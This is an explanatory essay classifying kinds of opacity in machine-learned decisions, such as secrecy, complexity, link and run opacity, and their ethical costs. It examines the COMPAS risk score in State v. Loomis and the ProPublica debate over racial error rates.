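# Types of epistemic inaccessibility in machine learning and the ethical problems each creates

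## What it means for a machine-learned decision to be inaccessible

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such rules to estimate whether a borrower will repay, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts consider their estimates of whether a defendant is likely to offend again. The rule's output informs a decision about one person, the *decision subject*. The organisation that uses the software for this purpose is the *deployer*, which is often separate from the *developer*, the organisation that built it.

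A machine-learned decision is *epistemically inaccessible* to a person who cannot know or understand facts about the decision process that matter for that person's purpose ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Scholars mostly call this *opacity*. For example, a loan applicant who asks why she was refused may get no reply, a page of figures she cannot understand, or a reason that played no part in the refusal. Much of the debate starts from a definition by philosophers of science, who wanted to know whether scientists may trust computer simulations that no human being can check. Ethicists and lawyers adopted the idea when computers began to classify people. The cause of the inaccessibility matters a great deal to them, because a court order may reveal a secret formula but does not help when experts already have the formula and still cannot understand it.

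### From past loans to a score

Suppose a bank wants to automate part of its lending. It has records of 200,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, age, existing debts and time at the current address, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. These records are the *training data*.

The *training procedure* turns them into a rule. The bank's developers first choose what form the rule will take. One of the simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact x about the borrower by a number w, its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability of default p between 0 and 1:

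z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights start with arbitrary values, so the probabilities are useless at first. The computer compares the probabilities with what the borrowers actually did and measures the overall error. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, and adjusts each weight accordingly. It repeats this, often many thousands of times, until the error hardly falls any more. The formula with its final weights is the *learned model*. Neural networks are trained in much the same way, but they chain many layers of small formulas like this one, with each layer taking the outputs of the one before. A network can have millions of weights or far more, and no single weight has to represent income or anything else a loan officer would recognise.

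Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not normally choose the values of the weights. They may therefore have no idea how a given weight contributes to what the system does.

Once the program is trained, an employee enters a new applicant's details and the program computes a probability, say 0.31. The bank compares this with a cut-off its managers picked, say 0.20. A *run* is one execution of the program on one machine with one set of inputs.

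Someone can know a lot about the data, the training procedure, the model or the run, and nothing about the other three. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, describes several ways in which training data can be inaccessible. The developer may withhold the data, there may be too much for anyone to check, or the system may have learned in an open environment such as the web, where nobody can reconstruct afterwards what influenced it. Engineers also often convert raw data into a numerical format that people can neither read nor convert back. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) introduces the term *learning opacity* for a difficulty with the training procedure, which is not knowing how it produced this model rather than another. The paper traces this difficulty to features that neural-network training shares with complex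 systems in nature, including sensitivity to starting conditions.

### Defining opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the definition that later writers often quote. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t at least one "epistemically relevant" element of the process. Opacity is therefore relative to an agent and a time. A bank's model may be opaque to a customer but not to a statistician, or it may be opaque to the statistician on Monday but not by Friday.

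Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. On his view, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

Much depends on the words "relevant" and "possibly". Humphreys leaves "relevant" fairly open. He remarks that it varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a mathematical proof will count a step as part of the justification where another finds it too trivial to mention. Zednik suggests that an element is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, observe that hardly anything would be essentially opaque if "possibly"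 meant logical possibility, since it is not contradictory for a human to check a trillion steps. They take the word to mean what people can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. This seems the right reading, but it means that what counts as essentially opaque can change. Zednik notes that better techniques for analysing models let people learn more with the same time and money, which reduces what they cannot know.

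Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to the emphasis on speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards by reading the code and the log. The obstacle is the size of the program and the way its parts interact. Humphreys himself later shifted the argument to neural networks, where the obstacle is internal representations that the computer constructs and that people cannot translate into their own terms. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, grants that such representations are hard to interpret but denies that scientists therefore lose control. Ratti argues that control comes in degrees and that scientists keep a good deal of it over other parts of the system.

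Durán and Formanek also base the definition on justification. They treat the relevant elements as the steps of an argument for believing the result. A process is opaque to X unless X can both access and survey all of those steps, where surveying means checking a finite argument in a finite time. A programmer who understands the circuits of a processor and writes a two-word greeting in machine code can justify every step of its execution. With a large neural network, a person can have access without being able to survey. If a bank hands over every weight, the recipient has complete access but still cannot check the whole.

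Durán and Formanek argue that people may believe the output of a process they cannot survey if they have good evidence that the process is reliable, a position they call computational reliabilism. Such evidence can come from testing the program against known results, from checking that its output holds up when assumptions change, from its record of past successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. They were writing about simulations but expected much of the argument to apply to other uses of computers.

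If a bank's model has predicted defaults well over many thousands of loans, the bank has a reason to rely on it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces the whole worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying actions to one another. On this view, someone who asks why a credit card application failed wants reasons that could justify the refusal, and a causal explanation is not enough. The model's track record shows a rejected applicant that the bank is usually right, but it gives her nothing about her own case that she could dispute.

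### Inaccessible to whom, and for what purpose

Humphreys's X therefore has to be specified each time. Zednik does this for a loan-scoring system much like the invented one, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues. The teller who enters the application has to know that the date of birth is written as year, month, day, or the score will be meaningless. The employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant needs to know which facts about her counted against her. Earlier borrowers, whose records went into the training data, may want to know which of their details the bank still holds. A regulator must find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the score. If it does, an engineer has to locate the internal variables responsible before anyone can fix the problem.

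A complete printout of the weights would help the engineer somewhat and the others hardly at all. Zednik concludes that for several of these people, transparency involves looking at the incomes, addresses and birthplaces that the variables stand for, rather than inside the "black box".

Whether a model is opaque to someone depends as much on their purpose as on their role. Facchini and Termine criticise what they see as computer scientists' habit of treating opacity as a built-in property of complicated models, with decision trees and linear formulas as the standard of transparency. Some researchers who study human vision find a deep neural network more transparent than a set of explicit rules, because it suggests how brain-like machinery could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may find a neural network and a simple decision tree equally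 opaque, since neither describes the mechanism. In lending, a short list of rules is transparent to someone who wants to predict the bank's next decision, but it may give an economist no explanation of why people default.

### The published classifications

Later authors keep returning to the list in Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters, credit scores and search engines. The list consists of intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from how machine-learning algorithms work at large scale. In this last form, the computer optimises over a great many variables at once, and the result does not fit the scale or style of human reasoning. All three concern a person's access to the machinery. Facchini and Termine object that such a list leaves out what the system has learned from its data. It also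 leaves out knowledge that is divided among several people.

Creel asks what competent people with full access still fail to understand, deliberately setting aside secrecy and lack of skill. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, and *structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular execution, on its actual hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, which reading the code would not reveal. Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An engineer can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an input and still be unable to say what general rule the network implements. The account covers the machinery well but, by design, does not address institutions.

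Facchini and Termine divide opacity differently. *Access opacity* is difficulty in getting at the elements that explain how a system behaves. They treat Burrell's forms of opacity as its causes: the designers' policies, the user's background and the system's complexity. *Link opacity* arises when users can learn too little from a model about the phenomenon it represents. *Semantic opacity* means that people can attach no meaning to what the model stores or to the steps of its calculation. The weights of a neural network, for example, are the values that keep the prediction error low, and they come with no further interpretation.

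Facchini and Termine discuss link opacity only in science, but the idea also applies to decisions about people. There, it means not knowing whether, or why, the patterns a model has learned correspond to what it should measure. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network sorted them by weather. An officer could have known every weight in the network without knowing that it relied on the weather.

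*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) groups eight sources of opacity into three categories, in an attempt to unify the earlier lists. The architectural sources are complexity and "foreign representation", which means that the system stores information whose form or content is alien to people. The analytical sources are missing skills, missing tools and insufficient resources, such as time, money or computing power. The socio-technical sources are intentional concealment, lost knowledge and *epistemic dependence*, which arises when people must rely on colleagues whose work they cannot assess. Lost knowledge shows why Humphreys was right to mention time. Many firms still run software written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and systems that people once understood are becoming opaque as the last programmers who know it retire.

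Even this list has gaps. Mann and colleagues do not count link opacity separately, because they regard it as a consequence of complexity and foreign representation together. That seems doubtful for decisions about people, because a lender could use a readable formula with three terms and still not know whether one of them tracks a borrower's ability to repay or only the habits of past loan officers. For brevity, they also do not distinguish levels of a system, so their list omits the difference between a program and one run of it.

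Müller classifies opacity by who doesn't know how a system reached its output. Under *shallow opacity*, the decision subject does not know, but the institution could find out. Under *standard opacity*, the experts do not know either. *Deep opacity* is ignorance that no expert could remove, because nobody can say in advance what future methods will extract from a set of data. Müller uses this to question whether people can give informed consent to the use of that data. The scheme centres on power, unlike the more technical lists, but it includes little about the causes of ignorance. For example, a customer whose bank refuses to explain a decision and a customer who cannot understand the bank's explanation may both count as shallow cases, though they need different kinds of help.

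### What can go wrong ethically

Not knowing how a decision was made does not always harm people. Mann and colleagues mention good reasons for concealment, such as sparing users the details behind a simple interface or stopping people from gaming a system. A bank that published its fraud checks in full, for example, would mostly help fraudsters.

Writers on opacity worry first about unfair treatment. If past loan officers turned down people from certain districts, a model trained on their decisions can continue the practice. Opacity makes this unfairness harder to find and correct, though it does not create it. Müller concludes in the survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a political response has to deal with bias and opacity together.

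A lack of accountability is a separate problem. *Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to others, who can question it and impose consequences. Inaccessibility can break this relation because the bank may have no explanation to give, or the applicant and the regulator may lack what they need to question the one they get. This also weakens *contestability*, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and getting it corrected. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity Governing Intelligence Beyond Understanding* concedes that human institutions have always been opaque, but adds that people can question and appeal against a flawed human judgment, whereas ordinary appeals can hardly keep up with a system that processes millions of decisions a day.

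Opacity can lead people to trust a system too little or too much. Creel reports that doctors decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even when those programs have reduced errors. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, cites research on automation bias, the tendency to credit an automated system with better analysis than one's own. An opaque system can worsen this bias because some users assume that a system they cannot follow must be sophisticated.

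Chesterman, a legal scholar, distinguishes three kinds of harm from opacity. It may lead to *inferior* decisions, because nobody can catch mistakes. An audit of one program for screening job applicants found that its two strongest signs of good performance were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school; without the audit, the employer might have kept relying on them. Opacity may also hide *impermissible* decisions, which rest on grounds such as race or gender that a decision-maker may not use even where the statistics seem to support them. Finally, it may make a decision *illegitimate* when the decision's authority depends on public reasoning as much as on the answer. Judges, for example, must normally give reasons, and reaching the correct sentence does not make up for failing to give them.

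The objections that inaccessible decisions can be inferior, impermissible or illegitimate rest on different moral grounds. Better results would answer the first, which concerns consequences, but not the second, which concerns what nobody may do to a person. The third concerns proper authority and process, and how much legitimacy requires depends on the field. Chesterman notes that medicine accepts drugs whose workings nobody understands if trials show a net benefit, while legal decisions call for an individual assessment. Lending falls somewhere between the two, which is one reason people disagree about what a bank owes the applicants it rejects.

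Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, as Müller reports, suspect a double standard in demanding transparency from machines, because people often explain their own decisions badly and are still allowed to make them. This objection counts against anyone who insists on complete transparency. It is weaker against Müller's more modest demand that the people who use a system justify its decisions to an extent that rises with the stakes.

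### One refused loan, eight ways of not knowing

Suppose Ana, a nurse, applies to the invented bank for a €12,000 loan and the bank refuses. In each of the eight versions of the story below, a different obstacle keeps her from learning the facts.

The bank may know exactly which items raised Ana's risk score but refuse to tell her, saying the formula is a trade secret. This is *secrecy*, where someone who has the information withholds it. If the bank instead sends her the whole formula and its weights, but she cannot tell from them what counted against her, the problem is *lack of expertise*. If a loan officer signs the refusal and nobody mentions a scoring system, the problem is *concealed use*, and Ana does not know there is a score to ask about.

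If the bank then gives an independent statistician access to everything, she can recompute Ana's score exactly. But the model is a neural network with millions of weights, and she cannot say what about Ana's finances produced the result. This is *complexity opacity*, which remains even for experts with full access. Under *link opacity*, the statistician does discover that two changes of address in three years raised the score, but nobody knows whether moving house has anything to do with repaying a debt, or why the two went together in the old records.

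*Run opacity* occurs when people understand the model but cannot find out what happened when it processed a particular case. For example, Ana's income may have failed to load, so the program entered a zero, and the bank kept no log. An *unfaithful explanation* is a stated reason that is not what produced the output. The bank might tell Ana that her income was too low when it would have refused her at twice the income because of her postcode. *Dispersed knowledge* occurs when each party can describe its own part in a decision but none can account for the result. For example, one company may have supplied Ana's address history, another trained the model, and the bank set the cut-off.

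The published lists cover these eight kinds unevenly.

| Kind | Nearest entries in the published lists |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secrecy (Burrell); intentional concealment (Mann and colleagues); shallow opacity (Müller); proprietary opacity (Chesterman) |
| Lack of expertise | Technical illiteracy (Burrell); missing skills (Mann and colleagues); complex opacity (Chesterman) |
| Concealed use | No separate entry |
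| Complexity opacity | Opacity from scale (Burrell); lack of functional transparency (Creel); access and semantic opacity (Facchini and Termine); complexity and foreign representation (Mann and colleagues); standard opacity (Müller); natural opacity (Chesterman) |
| Link opacity | Link opacity (Facchini and Termine) |
| Run opacity | Lack of run transparency (Creel) |
| Unfaithful explanation | No separate entry |
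| Dispersed knowledge | Epistemic dependence (Mann and colleagues), in part |

The term "complex" in the table can be confusing. Chesterman calls a system's opacity "complex" when laypeople cannot understand the system but specialists can explain it, so a court can call an expert witness. When specialists cannot explain it either, Chesterman calls the opacity "natural".

Concealed use and unfaithful explanation probably have no entry because all of these lists begin with somebody who faces an output and knows that she does not understand it. When Ana has only the loan officer's letter, she does not know that there was an output, and when she is given a false reason, she believes that she understands it. Concealed use resembles secrecy in that somebody is withholding a fact, but an applicant can complain about a secret formula only if she knows it exists. The lists cover dispersed knowledge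 only in part. Mann and colleagues describe collaborators who cannot judge one another's contributions, whereas Ana's refusal involves separate companies, and it may be nobody's job to combine what they know.

Suppose the model's only fault is that it raises the risk score of everyone in Ana's district, where most people share her ethnic background. Any of the eight obstacles could hide that fault, and the discrimination against her would be the same whichever one did. Suppose instead that the refusal was correct, and that a fair and careful loan officer would also have refused her. The false reason would still mislead her, and she would still have had no chance to object to a scoring system that nobody told her about. It is less obvious that the secret formula or the missing log would wrong her. Does each kind of inaccessibility produce a different wrong, or do they all hide the same ones?

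## A secret risk score in a criminal sentence: State v. Loomis

Secrecy seems the easiest of the eight obstacles to remove, because somebody already has the information and could disclose it. In the best-known example, an American judge cited a risk score when sentencing a man to prison, although neither of them could see how the program had calculated it.

Early one morning in February 2013, somebody fired two rounds from a sawn-off shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, injuring nobody. As Chesterman recounts, police soon found a car two miles away and chased it until it hit a snowdrift. They arrested the driver, Eric Loomis, who was 31, and a passenger. Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had also been driving during the shooting. He said he had driven the car only afterwards, and his lawyer pointed out in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that tests had ruled him out as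 the source of DNA on the gun. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three more serious charges, on terms that still let the judge consider them at sentencing.

Judge Scott Horne then ordered a presentence investigation, a report by a corrections officer on the defendant's background. The officer attached scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program developed by Northpointe (now equivant) to help corrections departments plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS combines facts from the criminal file with answers from an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: offending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

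The presentence report included a caution that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as reasons for a particular sentence. In August 2013 Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history under supervision), and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

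Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that a judge who saw the COMPAS bar charts could not know how the program compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe treated the method as a *trade secret* (commercially valuable information that its owner keeps confidential) and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Horne refused the request, saying he would have imposed exactly the same sentence if the report had never mentioned COMPAS.

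### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

In July 2016 the justices unanimously upheld the sentence. Loomis had argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He claimed that it violated his rights to be sentenced on accurate information, to receive an individualized sentence, and not to be sentenced on the basis of his gender.

He relied for the first of these claims on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of a confidential section of a presentence report. The US Supreme Court held that this denied due process, since the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as Horne. He could see the scores, check the listed answers about his record, and argue that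 other facts made the scores misleading.

The justices did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and carry five written warnings:

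- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Users must keep monitoring such tools as populations change.
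- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile with what Horne said at sentencing, when he listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. The justices accepted his later statement that the score had only reinforced a conclusion he had already reached, and found that he had given it little or no weight. But Rosenberg noted that the intermediate appeals court had described the score as a factor Horne had relied on.

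Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may *consider* a COMPAS score but may not *rely* on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand the tool it was ruling on. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the majority refused without giving a reason.

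The warnings give judges reason to doubt a COMPAS score but no way to act on that doubt. A judge who reads that some studies question how COMPAS rates minority offenders still does not know whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Judges may also want help predicting who will reoffend, and Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) presents risk assessments as a potential solution to their anxiety about having to do so. The developer, equivant, took the decision as an endorsement and subtitled its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

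### What secrecy took from Loomis

COMPAS is a good case for isolating secrecy because its formula may not be very complicated. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, point out that it is not a product of modern machine learning at all. Northpointe built it from years of sociological research. The company's own documentation gives the general form of the score for violent reoffending:

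score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

"Noncompliance" includes breaking the terms of probation. Each of the last three items is a subscale that combines several questionnaire answers. Northpointe has published which answers go into which subscale, but not how the answers combine or the values of the weights w. An expert with those numbers could probably explain the score to a court in an afternoon.

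Loomis could check some of the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could dispute any answer that was wrong. The whole questionnaire has 137 items, and according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the great majority concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Without the weights, a defendant cannot know which errors to look for, or whether an error he finds is harmless or has moved him from medium risk to high.

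Loomis also could not question the weights. A defendant might reasonably object that a formula counts youth too heavily, or that it should not count unemployment at all, but he first has to know what the formula counts. The accounts of this conflicted. Thompson testified that the risk charts depended on age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Northpointe's guide for practitioners added criminal associates and substance abuse. *Machine Bias*, by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that the company, when asked, said the formula included education levels and whether a defendant had a job.

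The argument about gender had the same problem. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS used gender only to compare each offender with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its account, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the two sides disagreed because the method was proprietary. The court still concluded that COMPAS's use of gender promoted accuracy, though nobody in the courtroom could describe the calculation.

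Loomis's greatest loss was the chance to show that the score was wrong for him in particular. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a computed risk score in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances that the assessment does not account for. It also warns that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. To show that his case was among the 10 per cent, Loomis would have had to know which of his circumstances the score already reflected. He could have pointed to his infant son or his training as a tattoo artist, but he could not have shown whether COMPAS had already taken these facts into account.

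Horne may also have counted much of Loomis's criminal record twice. He named Loomis's history and the risk assessment as separate reasons, and later said that the assessment had reinforced his view. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, and the assessment could support his view only to the extent that it added other information. Because the scoring method was secret, nobody could tell how much it added.

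The case of another prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, shows how these losses combine. A parole board refused to release him after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and he noticed the error on his form only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Unlike Loomis, he had found a false input, but he needed the formula to show its effect.

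### What outsiders could learn without the formula

Outsiders were able to investigate a separate question, whether COMPAS treats racial groups unfairly, without knowing the formula. They needed many people's scores and a record of what those people did next.

ProPublica's reporters got the scores through a public records request in Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes their method. The reporters received scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffending if a new offence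 led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated scores from 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk, and compared predictions with outcomes for 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
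| Share rated low risk among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk score. After adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score.

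In the same data, 61.2 per cent of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with such a score. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. ProPublica published these findings two months before the Wisconsin justices held that COMPAS's use of gender promoted accuracy.

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. It pointed to the last row of the table and argued that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since in each group about six in ten people with such a score went on to reoffend. Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important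 error in the data. Among people it could not have followed for a full two years, ProPublica had correctly removed people who had not reoffended but kept some who had. This error makes the base rates in the table too high, but it does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any test with a yes-or-no result:

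FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the test wrongly rates as higher risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly rates as low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.

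The identity comes from counting. Suppose a test has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, so p is 0.5. The test correctly flags 60 per cent of them, or 300 people. Since only 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, it must flag 500 in all, including 200 who do not reoffend. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In the second group, 400 people reoffend, so p is 0.4. The test correctly flags 240 of them and must flag 400 people in all, 160 of them wrongly. This group has 600 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is about 0.27.

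The test is equally trustworthy in both groups in Northpointe's sense, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to get a bad score if they are in the first group. Unless a test predicts perfectly, its designer cannot equalise PPV, FNR and FPR between groups with different base rates. Somebody has to make a moral choice about which of these matters most, and publishing the formula would not have settled that choice.

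The identity does not show that COMPAS is fair, however. In Broward County the false negative rates also differed, which widened the gap in false positive rates beyond what the base rates alone would produce. The base rates are calculated from arrests. If police more readily arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than the defendants' conduct.

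Rudin and colleagues think this debate concentrated on the wrong fault. They argue that people will go on disagreeing about which definition of fairness is correct, whereas a court could simply require a published formula. They also try to show that secrecy had misled ProPublica. Northpointe's documentation implies that the score falls by the same amount for each year of age. To test this, they looked at the lowest scores at each age in the Broward data, which mostly belonged to people with no earlier record. If the documentation were right, those scores should have formed a straight line, but they formed a bent one. In their preprint, they estimate that the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

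This matters for race because Black and white defendants in the data differed in age and criminal history. If an analyst misestimates the effect of age, some of it can look like an effect of race. ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age bands. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age effect from the score and found that adding race hardly improved their predictions of the remainder. They conclude that COMPAS may depend only weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

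The researchers could not confirm this, because they had none of the answers to the questions about education, work and substance abuse and could not compare their reconstruction with the real formula. Their study is better evidence for their complaint about secrecy than for their conclusion about race, since two competent teams reached opposite results about a program its owner could have described exactly. The researchers also found people with long criminal records and very low scores. One man with convictions for cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had the lowest possible score, and they could not tell whether a clerk had mistyped his record or the formula really gave that result.

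Openness would not have removed the racial disparity in error rates. Rudin and colleagues found that a transparent model using only a defendant's age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They favor openness because it would let everyone argue about the same facts. They also doubt that courts need trade secrets to encourage companies to invent such tools, since simple public formulas based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

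### Whether secrecy is a wrong in itself

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) argues that good results are not enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold power must also exercise it in the right way, which Lazar calls *procedural legitimacy*, and have a right to hold it, which he calls *authority*. On this view, secrecy matters for more than the mistakes and discrimination it can hide, and Loomis could have a complaint even if his scores were accurate and six years was the right sentence.

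Legitimacy requires, among other things, that officials follow known rules, treat like cases alike and answer to people who can challenge them. People can hold officials to these standards only if they can tell whether officials are meeting them. Officials' authority comes from the community's authorisation, which Lazar compares to consent, and consent means little when people do not know what they are agreeing to. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it chose. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you cannot know that this person has any authority, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give them any.

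He derives a *publicity requirement* from this, which is that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. A secret sentencing formula fails this requirement even if it is accurate, because citizens cannot find out which rules it applies or whether a court may use those rules.

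Chouldechova's identity strengthens the argument because it means someone had to decide whether COMPAS should equalise the meaning of a score or the rate of false alarms. Lazar observes that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness over another. Legislators making such a choice would have to do so in public and face voters afterwards.

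On Lazar's account, officials owe the explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the defendant. Loomis might have no personal grievance if his sentence was correct, but other citizens of Wisconsin would still have a grievance. They do not need an explanation of every sentence, and it may be enough that officials can explain how the system works in general and account for a particular decision when someone asks.

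A defender of the Wisconsin ruling can answer that a judge's reasoning is hidden as well. Horne may have had motives that he did not mention or even notice, and juries do not have to give reasons at all. This is an example of a more general complaint that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people.

The reply is partly right, but the law requires judges to state reasons that a higher court can test, not to give access to their minds. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning has misused the court's discretion, and that alone is a ground for appeal. Loomis's lawyers could question Horne's reasons at a later hearing, and Horne had to answer, but they had nobody to question about the weights. Juries are a harder case for Lazar, though the public at least knows how courts select jurors, what evidence jurors hear and what instructions they receive.

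Still, the comparison exposes a weakness in the ruling. The justices could not inspect how the score was calculated, but they upheld the sentence largely because Horne said that the score had made no difference. Nobody can inspect his reasoning to verify that either, and Horne himself may not have known whether the score influenced him.

The other defence, that the score was only one factor among several, has some merit. If a judge publicly states reasons that would justify the sentence on their own, citizens can examine those reasons and ignore the score, which is presumably why the justices required independent support. In that situation secrecy is only a small wrong, but the score is also of little use. Judges most want a risk assessment in borderline cases, where the other factors leave them undecided, and there a secret score may determine whether the defendant goes home. In *Gardner*,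 the judge's partial reliance on the undisclosed information was enough for a violation. A factor with a modest influence on each sentence can also have a large total effect when judges see it in thousands of cases.

### Trade secrets in criminal courts since the ruling

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin decision in place. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, regards secrecy as a familiar problem for the law, because a judge can order a company to disclose what it knows. Loomis's experience suggests that the difficulty is getting judges to do so.

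The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should never let developers withhold evidence from criminal defendants because it is a trade secret. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's methods, and a defendant is not a competitor. If a company fears a leak, the judge can issue a *protective order*, which lets the defence examine the material but not share it.

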